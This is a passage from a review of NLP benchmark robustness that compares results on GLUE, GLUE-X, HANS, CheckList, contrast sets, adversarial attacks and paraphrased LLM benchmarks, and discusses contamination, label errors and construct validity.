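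Their finished models also generalised to different datasets. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model scored 89.0% on MNLI and the largest OLMo2 model 87.4%. OPT led by 74.7% to 53.7% on SciTail, a set of science sentences, but OLMo2 led by 66.9% to 48.6% on PAWS. Guessing gives 50% on both. Either model could therefore have looked like the better generaliser if the study had tested only one new dataset. The study covers only natural language inference, and Boglioni and colleagues couldn't establish whether the pretraining data included the test sets.

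Two studies from 2026 differ on how far in-distribution results carry over. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* looked for measures of a model's internal vectors that would predict its loss on computer code. Some correlated strongly with that loss, but the model's in-distribution loss predicted it better than any of them.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages, for which the distance between training and test data can be calculated exactly. On the original language, fine-tuned models did better than models that had only seen examples in a prompt. But on altered versions of the language, the two did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the version closest to the original.

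### What improved after BERT

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested newer and larger models in four ways: on new domains and challenge sets, with CheckList, on contrast sets and with adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, using 101 pairs of training and test datasets collected from recent papers.

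Many domain changes no longer lowered scores much. For 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than 3% on the new data. MNLI's mismatched genres and SNLI were no longer hard for models trained on MNLI, although GLUE-X uses both as new test data. Losses were still larger on almost all the pairs for paraphrase detection and for checking factual claims.

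On challenge sets, some of the weaknesses found in BERT and its predecessors had nearly disappeared. The table compares results from earlier studies with the best result that Gupta and colleagues obtained from any model with at least 85% in-domain accuracy.

| Test | Earlier result | Best newer model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 64.1% (DIIN) | 88.4% |
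| HANS, lexical overlap | 62% (BERT, average of 100 runs) | 98.9% |
| HANS, subsequence | About 50% (BERT) | 70.3% |
| HANS, constituent | About 50% (BERT) | 71.2% |
| IMDb contrast set, edited reviews | 84.2% (BERT) | 95.7% |
| PAWS, scrambled Quora questions | Below 40% (leading models in 2019) | 50.9% |

The comparison favours the newer models, because each figure in the last column comes from whichever model did best on that test. The earlier figures also come from different experiments, since BERT was not among the 19 models. Still, selection alone cannot explain gains of 25 points or more, nor can it explain the remaining failure on PAWS. Even the best of the newer models was close to guessing on PAWS, 42 points below its accuracy on ordinary paraphrase items.

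Better training data may help as much as a larger model. Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI, a newer inference dataset. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's test items, but its accuracy did not drop much on any of the three parts of HANS. Part of that advantage is automatic, since accuracy can fall by fewer points from 78% than from 92%.

Models made less progress on CheckList. All 19 models scored above 89% on ordinary Quora question pairs, but the weakest averaged only 51% on the 53 CheckList tests for that task. No model reached 95% on even half of the tests, and on seven tests no model exceeded 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and accuracy on some tests fell by 10 points or more from one size to the next.

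Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on contrast sets, with eight examples per task in the prompt. Its consistency was well above Gardner and colleagues' figures on four datasets, including Quoref, ROPES and IMDb, but it was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ, it scored higher than earlier models on the original questions without a matching gain in consistency. Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset.

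The results under attack are harder to interpret. By the usual measure, TextFooler changed 94.9% of the largest GPT-2 model's correct MNLI answers, almost the same as the 95.1% that Morris and colleagues found for BERT. The success rate fell to 6% when Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the edit kept the correct label and got past a separate program trained to detect edited text.

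That low figure is for the model and the detector together, so it isn't evidence that GPT-2 had become more robust than BERT. The detector had also trained on TextFooler's edits. For DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters, the success rate on MNLI fell by a smaller average of about 51 points. For most of the five attacks, GPT-4 classified roughly 40% of the edits to MNLI items as changing the correct label, though it made errors on an estimated 10% to 20% of items.

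### Why equal scores can hide large differences

GLUE and GLUE-X scores have a correlation of 0.96, but McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs had almost the same MNLI accuracy and very different results on HANS. These findings are compatible because correlation depends on how widely the scores are spread.

If the benchmark scores of a group of models have standard deviation $s$, each extra benchmark point brings $k$ points on the new data, and the models scatter around the line with standard deviation $e$, the correlation is

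$$r=\frac{ks}{\sqrt{k^{2}s^{2}+e^{2}}}.$$

For the 19 models in GLUE-X, $s$ is 2.9, $k$ is 1.2 and $e$ is 1.0, which gives a correlation of 0.96. If a researcher looked only at models spread evenly over a one-point band of GLUE scores, $s$ would be 0.29 and the correlation would be 0.33, even though the line and the scatter around it had not changed.

Pairs of models changed rank order between GLUE and GLUE-X mostly when their GLUE scores were close. Of the 29 pairs whose GLUE scores differed, but by no more than a point, nine changed order. Of the 141 pairs further apart, only five did, and all five involved T5-small. No pair more than 2.3 points apart changed order.

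In one of the nine close pairs, RoBERTa-large leads T5-large by 87.83 to 87.70 on GLUE, but T5-large leads by 72.81 to 71.62 on GLUE-X. About three quarters of T5-large's lead comes from the new test data for MRPC, where the T5 models did suspiciously well. A narrow lead on GLUE-X, like one on GLUE, can therefore depend on a single task.

The 100 BERT runs are a more extreme case, with MNLI scores that spanned only 1.2 points and accuracy that spanned 50 points on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap is misleading. GLUE-X could not have shown such differences between runs, because Yang and colleagues kept only the trained copy of each model that did best on GLUE for each task. GLUE-X's overall score also averages 15 datasets, which reduces the effect of unusual results on any one of them.

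### The order of models, the size of the loss and the items that fail

"Accuracy predicts robustness" can mean that benchmark scores predict which of two models will do better on new data, how much accuracy a model will lose on that data, or which items it will get wrong, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The evidence best supports the claim that accuracy predicts the order of models by robustness, provided that their accuracy scores are a few points apart. Even then, the claim applies only to averages over several datasets, since the order of Boglioni and colleagues' two largest models depended on the test.

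A model's benchmark score alone is a poor guide to how far its score will fall on a new test. Researchers can predict the drop only after they have run other models on the same new test and can fit a line to the results. ELECTRA-large lost 2.6 points when the film-review sentences were replaced with other reviews, and 36 points when the grammar items were replaced with exam questions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes two tasks in which the change was a rephrased template. Accuracy fell from 98% to 71% on one and from 97% to 92% on the other.

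An average score does not show which items a model will get wrong. The same 2025 study tested ways to predict whether each answer would be right. On the two rephrased tasks, the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.60 and 0.49 as a predictor, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predictions based on the parts of the model's internal computation that cause its answers were more reliable across the ten changes tested.

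A model can score well on new data without relying on the words a person would. Yang and colleagues asked people to mark the words that justified each sentiment label, and compared them with the words that most influenced each model. RoBERTa-large, which ranked third on GLUE-X, had the lowest overlap of the 19 models, and the much weaker ELECTRA-small had the highest. On inference, though, RoBERTa-large had the second-highest overlap, so the measure may depend heavily on the dataset.

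### A change of domain is not a rewording

Most of these comparisons test only indirectly whether models handle rewording. When a tester replaces film reviews with product reviews, the topic, style, length and sometimes the labelling conventions all change together. GLUE-X has no pairs of original and reworded items, so it can't measure how often a model changes its answer when a question is reworded. A model could do well on product reviews and still be unstable when someone rewords one of them.

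*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats dataset bias, change of domain and adversarial robustness as three separate lines of research. There is little evidence that progress in one carries over to another. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tried a defence against adversarial attacks and a method for handling unfamiliar domains, each on both kinds of test. The two kinds of robustness were negatively correlated in one model, positively correlated in another and almost uncorrelated in the third. These results show no obvious link, but with only three models and a few conditions for each, they are weak evidence for any further conclusion.

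In tests that change only the wording, larger models are not consistently more robust. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured how much the quality of a model's output varied with the phrasing of its instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best and worst phrasing was 0.287 for small models and 0.217 for large ones. In the Qwen family, however, the gap was wider for the larger model.

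## Rewording the benchmarks of large language models

Large language models usually answer benchmark questions directly, without being fine-tuned on the task. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by Riccardo Lunardi and three colleagues, tested how far benchmark scores depend on wording. One model rewrote the questions, and 34 models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered both versions. The models' ranking barely changed, although most of their scores fell.

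The study used about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, and each question had four possible answers. The best known benchmark is MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Three others cover science, one tests reading comprehension, and one (HellaSwag) tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a short passage. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options and their order stayed the same.

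On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of the questions in a benchmark, and at least two different answers to the other 15% to 30%. The share of answers changed by a single paraphrase may be lower, because any of the five paraphrases of a question could change the answer. If 15% of questions get more than one answer, a single paraphrase changes the original answer on average for between 3% of questions (if only one of the five paraphrases has an effect on each) and 15% (if all five do).

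Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. Lunardi and colleagues had models reason through each question five times and take the majority answer. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3% among the models that could do this reliably, and consistency fell by about 7%.

### Whether the order of models holds

The study measured ranking stability with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If $C$ pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are $n$ models with no ties, then

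$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means about 28 pairs changed order. Lunardi and colleagues found values above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and as in GLUE-X, such a wide spread makes a stable order easy to achieve.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this finding. The researchers tested 23 models, the newest from August 2025, and concluded that small changes in wording can alter rankings significantly. They made one version of each item by replacing words with synonyms and another by rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive.

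Their published scores show that the instability of the rankings depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 13% to 86%, only two of the 253 pairs of models changed order when synonyms replaced the original words. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases, 12 pairs changed order. Seventeen of the 23 models scored between 32.7 and 39.8 out of 50 on AMEGA, and no pair more than 1.5 points apart changed order. The two studies therefore agree about models with clearly different scores.

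Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *Brittlebench* that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This third result is less alarming than it sounds, because even one swap between neighbours counts as a changed ranking. The main comparison has only eight models, which form 28 pairs, so Kendall's tau is still 0.93 after such a swap. The edits also include typos and stray spaces, not just paraphrases.

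### How far the scores fell

Lunardi and colleagues call the falls in accuracy significant, but the size is unclear from their figures. Average accuracy across all models was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original questions, it was 59% if the six benchmarks count equally and 55% if every question does. The average fall was therefore about five points if the 54% is an average over benchmarks, or about one point if it is an average over questions.

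They instead counted how many models did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. For each model, they simulated 1,000 tests by picking one of the six versions of each question at random. A model counted as doing worse if its original score was above the middle half of its simulated scores.

These simulated scores hardly vary, because the simulations used about 14,000 MMLU questions. If a model's success depends on the wording for a fifth of them, the standard deviation of the scores is less than 0.2 points. A model could therefore count as doing worse after losing a fraction of a point. The count is good evidence that scores tend to fall, but not that they fall by much.

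In the study by Kostić and colleagues, replacing words with synonyms lowered average MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6 points. For GPT-5-mini, the falls were 9.3 and 1.8 points. They conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust, but weak models have less accuracy to lose. With synonyms, the three models that scored above 84% lost about 15% of their margin above random guessing, while the six that scored between 57% and 66% lost 18% to 24% of theirs.

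The newest models in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase questions in three ways and recorded each model's largest drop in score, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7, while six open models lost between 0 and 1.2. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use.

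Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may have done little harm because language models standardise the wording, which can make a question easier. This would fit Srikanth and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa was usually more consistent on machine-written rewordings than on human ones. Typos, split words and similar errors within words did much more damage, lowering every model's score by between 6 and 10 points.

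### Models that give the same answer to everything

The consistency figures include some models that may not have been answering the questions. At the bottom of the table in Lunardi and colleagues' paper, six models have almost identical scores: 22% on ARC-Challenge, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU, 27% on OpenBookQA, 22% or 23% on RACE and 25% or 26% on SciQ.

The most likely explanation is that these models always chose the same option, such as the first, and that this option is correct for 22% of RACE questions. The scoring software may instead have treated unreadable replies as that option. Either would make the models perfectly consistent across paraphrases but usually wrong. Random guessing wouldn't produce this pattern, because the study used nearly 12,000 RACE questions and a guesser should score within about a point of 25%.

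These six lowest-scoring models affect one of the study's main findings. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (0.79). All six belong to the smaller group, where their low accuracy and near-perfect consistency pull the correlation down. Without them, it might be positive. Most of the five models whose MMLU scores stayed about the same may also be among these six. If so, nearly every model that was really answering the questions did worse.

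### BERT and GPT-5 on the same edited items

Most of these studies report only changes in accuracy. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) instead measured flip rates, and tested the smaller BERT alongside much newer models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were fine-tuned for each task, while five large language models were given only instructions. The newest, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were both from 2025 and designed to reason before answering.

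The test uses 17 kinds of edit, including misspellings, passive sentences, synonyms, negation, casual style and Singaporean English. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and people checked the edits for the four classification tasks in two stages. Four annotators first judged whether each edit made the intended change and read naturally. Between 50% and 93% passed, depending on the kind of edit. Annotators then labelled the edited items without seeing the original labels, and the researchers dropped items whose correct label was unclear. If an edit changed the correct label, a model had to give the new one.

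One task is coreference, which means working out who a pronoun refers to, such as "he" in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he was a bad guy". Another is SST-2, the film-review task from GLUE. The table gives the average flip rate over all 17 edits and the rate for negation alone.

| Task | BERT, all edits | GPT-5, all edits | DeepSeek R1, all edits | BERT, negation | GPT-5, negation | DeepSeek R1, negation |
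|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 12.7% | 7.7% | 10.5% | 25.5% | 22.4% | 30.6% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 6.5% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| Contradictions in dialogue | 8.8% | 8.4% | 8.2% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Entity recognition | 7.4% | 9.3% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

On coreference, nearly half of GPT-5's advantage over BERT comes from two edits that rearrange the participants in a sentence. When a sentence was made passive, BERT flipped on 35.8% of items and GPT-5 on 9.5%. When two names were swapped, the rates were 30.6% and 16.7%. BERT had also failed on passive sentences in HANS.

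Negation caused many flips in every model on the first three tasks, but the models didn't necessarily ignore it. Annotators gave a new label to 53% of the negated film reviews, 49% of the coreference items and 41% of the dialogues. A model that was right on the originals and ignored the negation would have flipped on about the same shares. GPT-5 flipped on only 16.7% of the reviews, so it usually took the negation into account.

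Negation was also the hardest edit in a set of school maths problems. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team. The question is how many students are not on the team, and the answer is 17. If the problem instead says that these fractions are *not* on the team, the answer is 7. GPT-5 flipped on 7% of the negated problems and DeepSeek R1 on 9%. The three older language models flipped on 15% to 18%, but averaged only 2.7% to 5.5% over all the edits.

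Larger models showed limited gains on the same problems. The average flip rate was 10.8% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 4.2% with 70 billion and 5.5% with 405 billion. For negation alone, the rates were 22%, 17% and 18%.

Each kind of edit has only about 100 items per task, so many of the differences could be due to chance. GPT-5's 22.4% for negated coreference items has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 32%, and DeepSeek R1's 30.6% has an interval of 22% to 40%. The averages are more reliable because they draw on up to 1,700 edited items per task. The five-point difference between BERT and GPT-5 on coreference is unlikely to be due to chance.

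### Ordinary variation between runs

The entity recognition results, where newer models look less stable than BERT, need more caution. In this task, a model picks out names, such as those of people, places and organisations, and gets an F1 score between 0 and 1 for each sentence. The percentages therefore show the average size of the change in that score, not the share of sentences on which a model went from right to wrong.

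Otmakhova and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at a temperature of 1, which makes a model's output partly random. They ran the other three large language models at 0, which removes most of that randomness. They don't report rerunning the unedited items, and they didn't subtract ordinary variation between runs from the flip rates.

That variation may explain much of the result. On entity recognition, DeepSeek R1's figure was at least 8.2% for all 17 edits, and GPT-5's was at least 6.3%. The lowest figures for BERT and the largest Llama model were 0.9% and 1.0%. If a model's answers vary by several per cent without any edit, every edit will seem to have at least that much effect. These results therefore don't establish that GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1 is less robust to wording than BERT on this task.

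*Brittlebench* has a similar problem. Romanou and colleagues calculate the same quantity as Srikanth and colleagues' wording share, the share of variation in a model's correctness that comes from the version of the question, and find that it is up to half for some models. However, they ran each test only once, and they acknowledge that the figure is an upper bound because it includes any variation between runs.

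### Two smaller tests from late 2025

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two models with about 7 billion parameters each, on 599 school science questions from the easy and hard parts of ARC. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased. Accuracy fell by six to ten percentage points. The largest fall was Mistral's on the easy questions, from 84% to 74%.

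The software checked that each paraphrase was long enough and different from the original, but not that it kept the same meaning. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found cases that added or left out information. Some of the fall in scores may therefore come from questions whose meaning had changed.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, built a larger test from four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased 31,610 questions. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases of each question, with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the 10,274 questions for which the model was right in all eight orders on only one or two of the three versions.

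Every question in the finished benchmark was selected because it had already caused trouble for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the benchmark is unsuitable for estimating how often rewording matters. As with AdvGLUE, the selection also puts that model at a disadvantage, and it was unsurprisingly the least consistent of the ten models tested.

Choi then trained three small models to restate each question and check that their answer still held. Consistency improved in five of six comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied less across the three versions of a maths question, with the average standard deviation falling from 0.26 to 0.20. But its accuracy on those questions also fell, from 73.8% to 68.5%.

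### Why rewording lowers scores

The next table compares the effects on accuracy. The figures for *RoParQ* come from the full set of questions, before the selection.

| Test | Models | Who reworded the questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | 34 models, up to 2024 | GPT-4o mini | About −1 or −5, on average |
| Navarro Carranza | Two small models, 2024 | Each other | −6 to −10 |
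| Choi, general knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | Gemini / Claude | −1.5 / +0.7 |
| Choi, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | Gemini / Claude | −5.9 / −1.5 |
| Kostić and colleagues, sentence structure | 23 models, up to August 2025 | Llama 3.3 | −1.6, on average |
| Kostić and colleagues, synonyms | 23 models, up to August 2025 | Llama 3.3 | −7.7, on average |
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5 / Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | GPT-4o | −5.7 / −0.4 |

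None of these figures covers a model released in 2026. They also don't directly measure robustness. A score can fall because the model memorised the original question during training, because it is sensitive to wording even on questions that weren't in its training data, or because the paraphrase is faulty.

Benchmark questions circulate online and can end up in training data, a problem called contamination, so it is reasonable to suspect that models have memorised some of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for copied text and flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. It also reworded 100 MMLU questions so that they referred to their subjects indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell by seven points overall, and by almost 20 points in law and in ethics, where the search had found a lot of contamination.

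This match is suggestive, but the 100 questions cover six subjects, which is only about 17 per subject. The study also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by only three to five points, depending on the category. If so, most of the 20-point falls must have another cause. Indirect references may make a question harder. The extent of contamination is also uncertain, because a second method, which tests whether models can reconstruct parts of the questions, flagged 72.5%.

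A check by Lunardi and colleagues suggests that, for most questions, models handle the original wording much as they handle a paraphrase. They counted how many different answers a model gave as they added more versions of each question, first starting with the original and then in reverse order, ending with the original. The results were nearly identical. Models therefore seem to change their answers about as often between two paraphrases as between the original and a paraphrase. If memorised wording were the main cause of instability, answers to two paraphrases should match more often than answers to the original and a paraphrase. The check is too coarse to rule out a small effect of memorised wording on accuracy.

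Some of the paraphrases were faulty. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. In Kostić and colleagues' synonym version, this became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong answer "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit", even though the software had instructions to preserve technical terms. A student who had learned the names of these theories would also find the new version harder, so part of the 7.7-point fall probably comes from damage to the questions.

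Choi's maths results support the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.9 points on Gemini's paraphrases and 1.5 on Claude's paraphrases of the same questions. Both sets replaced the original wording, so memorisation alone can't easily explain the difference. Either Gemini's paraphrases had more errors or their wording was harder for the model.

Lunardi and colleagues relied mainly on indirect evidence that their paraphrases were sound, and left manual checks to future work. As evidence, they cite a steady rise in the number of different answers as they added paraphrases, and equal accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases. But faulty paraphrases would also produce more answers, and the first and fifth could be equally faulty. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, the model has to choose how a passage continues, so completing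 an unfinished passage could leave no option that fits.

The scoring method can also lower scores when the wording changes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid scoring, which missed correct answers in an unexpected form. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied less and rankings were more stable. The study changed the instructions around the questions, so its result may not apply fully to paraphrased questions.

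Even so, the test procedure can affect scores more than paraphrasing does. Ministral-8B scored 50% on MMLU in Lunardi and colleagues' study and 61.7% in Kostić and colleagues', while Llama-3.1-8B scored 54% and 62.8%. Mistral Large scored 80% in both. The two studies used somewhat different sets of MMLU questions, but that would probably have affected Mistral Large too. More likely, the smaller models had trouble with the required answer format in one of the studies.

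### How to separate the causes

A better experiment would use two sets of questions, one that was public before the models' training and one that people wrote afterwards, with similar subjects, formats and difficulty. The same process would paraphrase both, and people as well as models would answer the originals and the paraphrases. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the model's accuracy gaps on the two sets, and $g_{\text{people}}$ the gap for people on the new set. If the causes simply add up, then

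$$\text{memorisation}=g_{\text{old}}-g_{\text{new}},\qquad \text{faulty or harder questions}=g_{\text{people}},\qquad \text{sensitivity to wording}=g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{people}}.$$

Suppose rewording lowers a model's score by six points on the old questions and four on the new ones, and lowers people's scores by one point. Memorisation then accounts for two points of the model's loss on the old questions, the quality of the paraphrases for one, and sensitivity to wording for three. The two points for memorisation are a minimum, because a model that has memorised a question may still recognise it when it is paraphrased. Different people should answer each version, so that nobody remembers an earlier answer, and each model should answer the same items several times to show how much its answers vary when the wording stays the same.

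Edits that change the correct answer would add a more direct test of memorisation. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the failures on negated maths problems as a sign of memorisation. A model that had memorised the varsity problem would still answer 17 after the edit, while a model that made an arithmetic mistake could give any number. Counting how many wrong answers match the old correct answer would help to distinguish the two, although a model that overlooked the "not" would also answer 17. Newly written problems would show how often models overlook the "not" without memorisation.

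Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing older benchmarks with newer ones. Older benchmarks have had more time to spread into training data, so more models should do worse on reworded versions of them. The correlation between a benchmark's release date and the number of models that did worse was in the expected direction, at −0.33, but not statistically significant. With only six benchmarks, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for significance.

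More benchmarks of the same age would not solve the problem. All six benchmarks appeared between April 2017 and September 2020, before any of the 34 models, so they could all have been in the training data. They also differ in subject and format, which could affect how well their questions can be paraphrased. The comparison counts the models that did worse, whether they lost a tenth of a point or ten points.

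## What a benchmark score can be said to measure

GLUE has "language understanding" in its full name, so a reader may take a score of 90 as a sign that a model understands language. Whether the score supports that conclusion is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot check a personality test against a direct measurement of personality.

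The argument from a score to understanding has three steps, and each needs different evidence.

| Step | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model did well on these test items | Correct labels and a suitable metric |
| Generalising | It would do about as well on more items of the same kind | A large, representative sample |
| Extrapolating | It would do well on other wordings, other kinds of text and other tasks, and so understands language | Results from those settings, and a definition of understanding |

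Evidence for one step in interpreting a score isn't evidence for the next. Testing a model on a million correctly labelled film reviews would measure very precisely how well it classifies film reviews, but wouldn't show whether it could understand a contract.

### Wrong labels and weak human baselines

Some official labels are doubtful. RTE, an inference task in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, has the premise "In most Pacific countries there are very few women in parliament." The premise is labelled as entailing that women are poorly represented in parliament, a conclusion that does not mention the Pacific. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* collects such cases. In one SuperGLUE reading item, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong.

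The same paper describes an experiment with WiC, the SuperGLUE task of deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Twenty-five people at a language technology conference labelled six items, and the majority disagreed with the official label on three. Six items are too few to show how common such disagreement is.

Doubtful labels matter for claims that models beat people, because only the models have learned the dataset's labelling patterns. At least one of the five leading systems on SuperGLUE outscored people on six of the ten tasks that the paper compares. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people scored 89.0 and the best of these systems scored 92.4. The human score came from a random 100 of the 3,245 test items. This sampling doesn't favour either side, but with so few items the difference could be due to chance.

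Other faults favour the models. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 on several others, and low pay may have lowered their scores. The human score for WiC averages individual people's results, while most of the other human scores use a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than one person. The paper concludes that nobody has shown that models are superhuman at these tasks, but concedes that nobody has shown the opposite under fair conditions.

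The scoring itself sometimes needs checking. The leaderboard's top system, Vega v2, scored −0.4 on SuperGLUE's broad diagnostic set, where guessing gives about 0 and the next four systems scored between 67.8 and 72.9. Since Vega v2 also scored 96.0 on RTE, an inference task, a faulty submission seems more likely than an inability to do inference.

### How many items a test needs

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask for test sets large enough to detect any difference between models that matters. Let $\delta$ be the difference in accuracy between two models, and $d$ the share of items on which exactly one of them is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items needed is roughly

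$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,d}{\delta^{2}}.$$

If $d$ is 3%, detecting a one-point difference takes about 2,300 items. Of the seven GLUE tasks that use accuracy, three (SST-2, MRPC and WNLI) have smaller test sets than that.

Comparing more accurate models requires larger tests. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as many items. The formula gives that figure if $d$ stays at 3%. If the models' disagreements become ten times rarer, as their errors do, ten times as many items would be enough.

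### Linzen's objection to familiar test items

A larger sample doesn't help if the test items contain the same shortcuts as the training items. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, makes this objection to GLUE and SuperGLUE. One of his examples is a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees the word "not". The rule is wrong in general, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping". But it works about as well on the test set as on the training set, because the same process produced both.

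The limit can be stated exactly. Let $g$ be the rule that the designers intended and $h$ a shortcut. On test items from a distribution $D$, their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of items on which they give different answers:

$$\big|\text{accuracy}_D(g)-\text{accuracy}_D(h)\big|\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[g(x)\ne h(x)\right].$$

Adding items from $D$ does not change this limit. Very few MNLI items contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so a model loses little accuracy on an ordinary MNLI test by using it.

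Linzen also objects that leaderboards don't account for how much text a model needed for pretraining. By his estimates, T5 used about 130 billion words, roughly 40 times as many as BERT, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. T5 scored about 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, and Linzen attributes this mainly to scale. A leaderboard score therefore reflects the combined effect of a model's design, data and computing power.

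That second objection matters to someone who wants machines to learn language as efficiently as people do, but an engineer choosing a finished model may not care how much text it needed. Linzen accepts that such comparisons are useful to engineers. The objection about shortcuts matters to both, because the engineer's users will also write sentences unlike the training data.

He proposes that experts write controlled tests of how a model ought to behave, and that nobody fine-tune a model on the benchmark used to test it. Large language models now usually meet the second condition because they answer from instructions alone. But their pretraining text may include the test questions, so skipping fine-tuning no longer guarantees that the test is new to the model.

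### Where GLUE fits among tests of generalisation

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers with 619 generalisation experiments and classified them in five ways:

- The motivation can be practical use, comparison with human cognition, fairness, or finding out whether a model learned the intended task.
- The type of generalisation can be to new combinations of known parts, grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains, or it can be robustness.
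- The kind of shift describes what changes between the two sets of data.
- The source of the shift can be natural differences, a deliberate split of natural data, or generated data.
- The locus is the stage at which the shift occurs, such as between pretraining and fine-tuning or between fine-tuning and testing.

The kind of shift follows from the probability of seeing a text $x$ with a label $y$:

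$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes, so the texts differ but a given text would still get the same label. In a label shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same text might get a different label. In a full shift, both change.

Hupkes and colleagues give HANS as an example of generated test data. The rest of the table applies their categories to GLUE and to GLUE-X, which takes models trained on GLUE's tasks and tests them on data from other sources.

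| Test items | Type of generalisation | Shift from fine-tuning data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most GLUE test sets, including MNLI matched | None of the six | Little or none | – |
| MNLI mismatched | Domain | Covariate | Natural |
| CoLA sentences from outside the training domain | Domain | Mainly covariate | Natural |
| GLUE diagnostic set | Robustness | Covariate | Generated by experts |
| HANS | Robustness | Covariate | Generated from templates |
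| GLUE-X | Mainly domain | Covariate, sometimes full | Mainly natural |

The exam questions in GLUE-X are a likely full shift, because their labels follow different rules from CoLA's.

The largest shift for BERT in GLUE is between pretraining and fine-tuning, when the task changes. A high GLUE score is therefore good evidence that pretraining helps with new tasks, but weak evidence that the fine-tuned model can handle new wording.

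### Whether any dataset can represent a general ability

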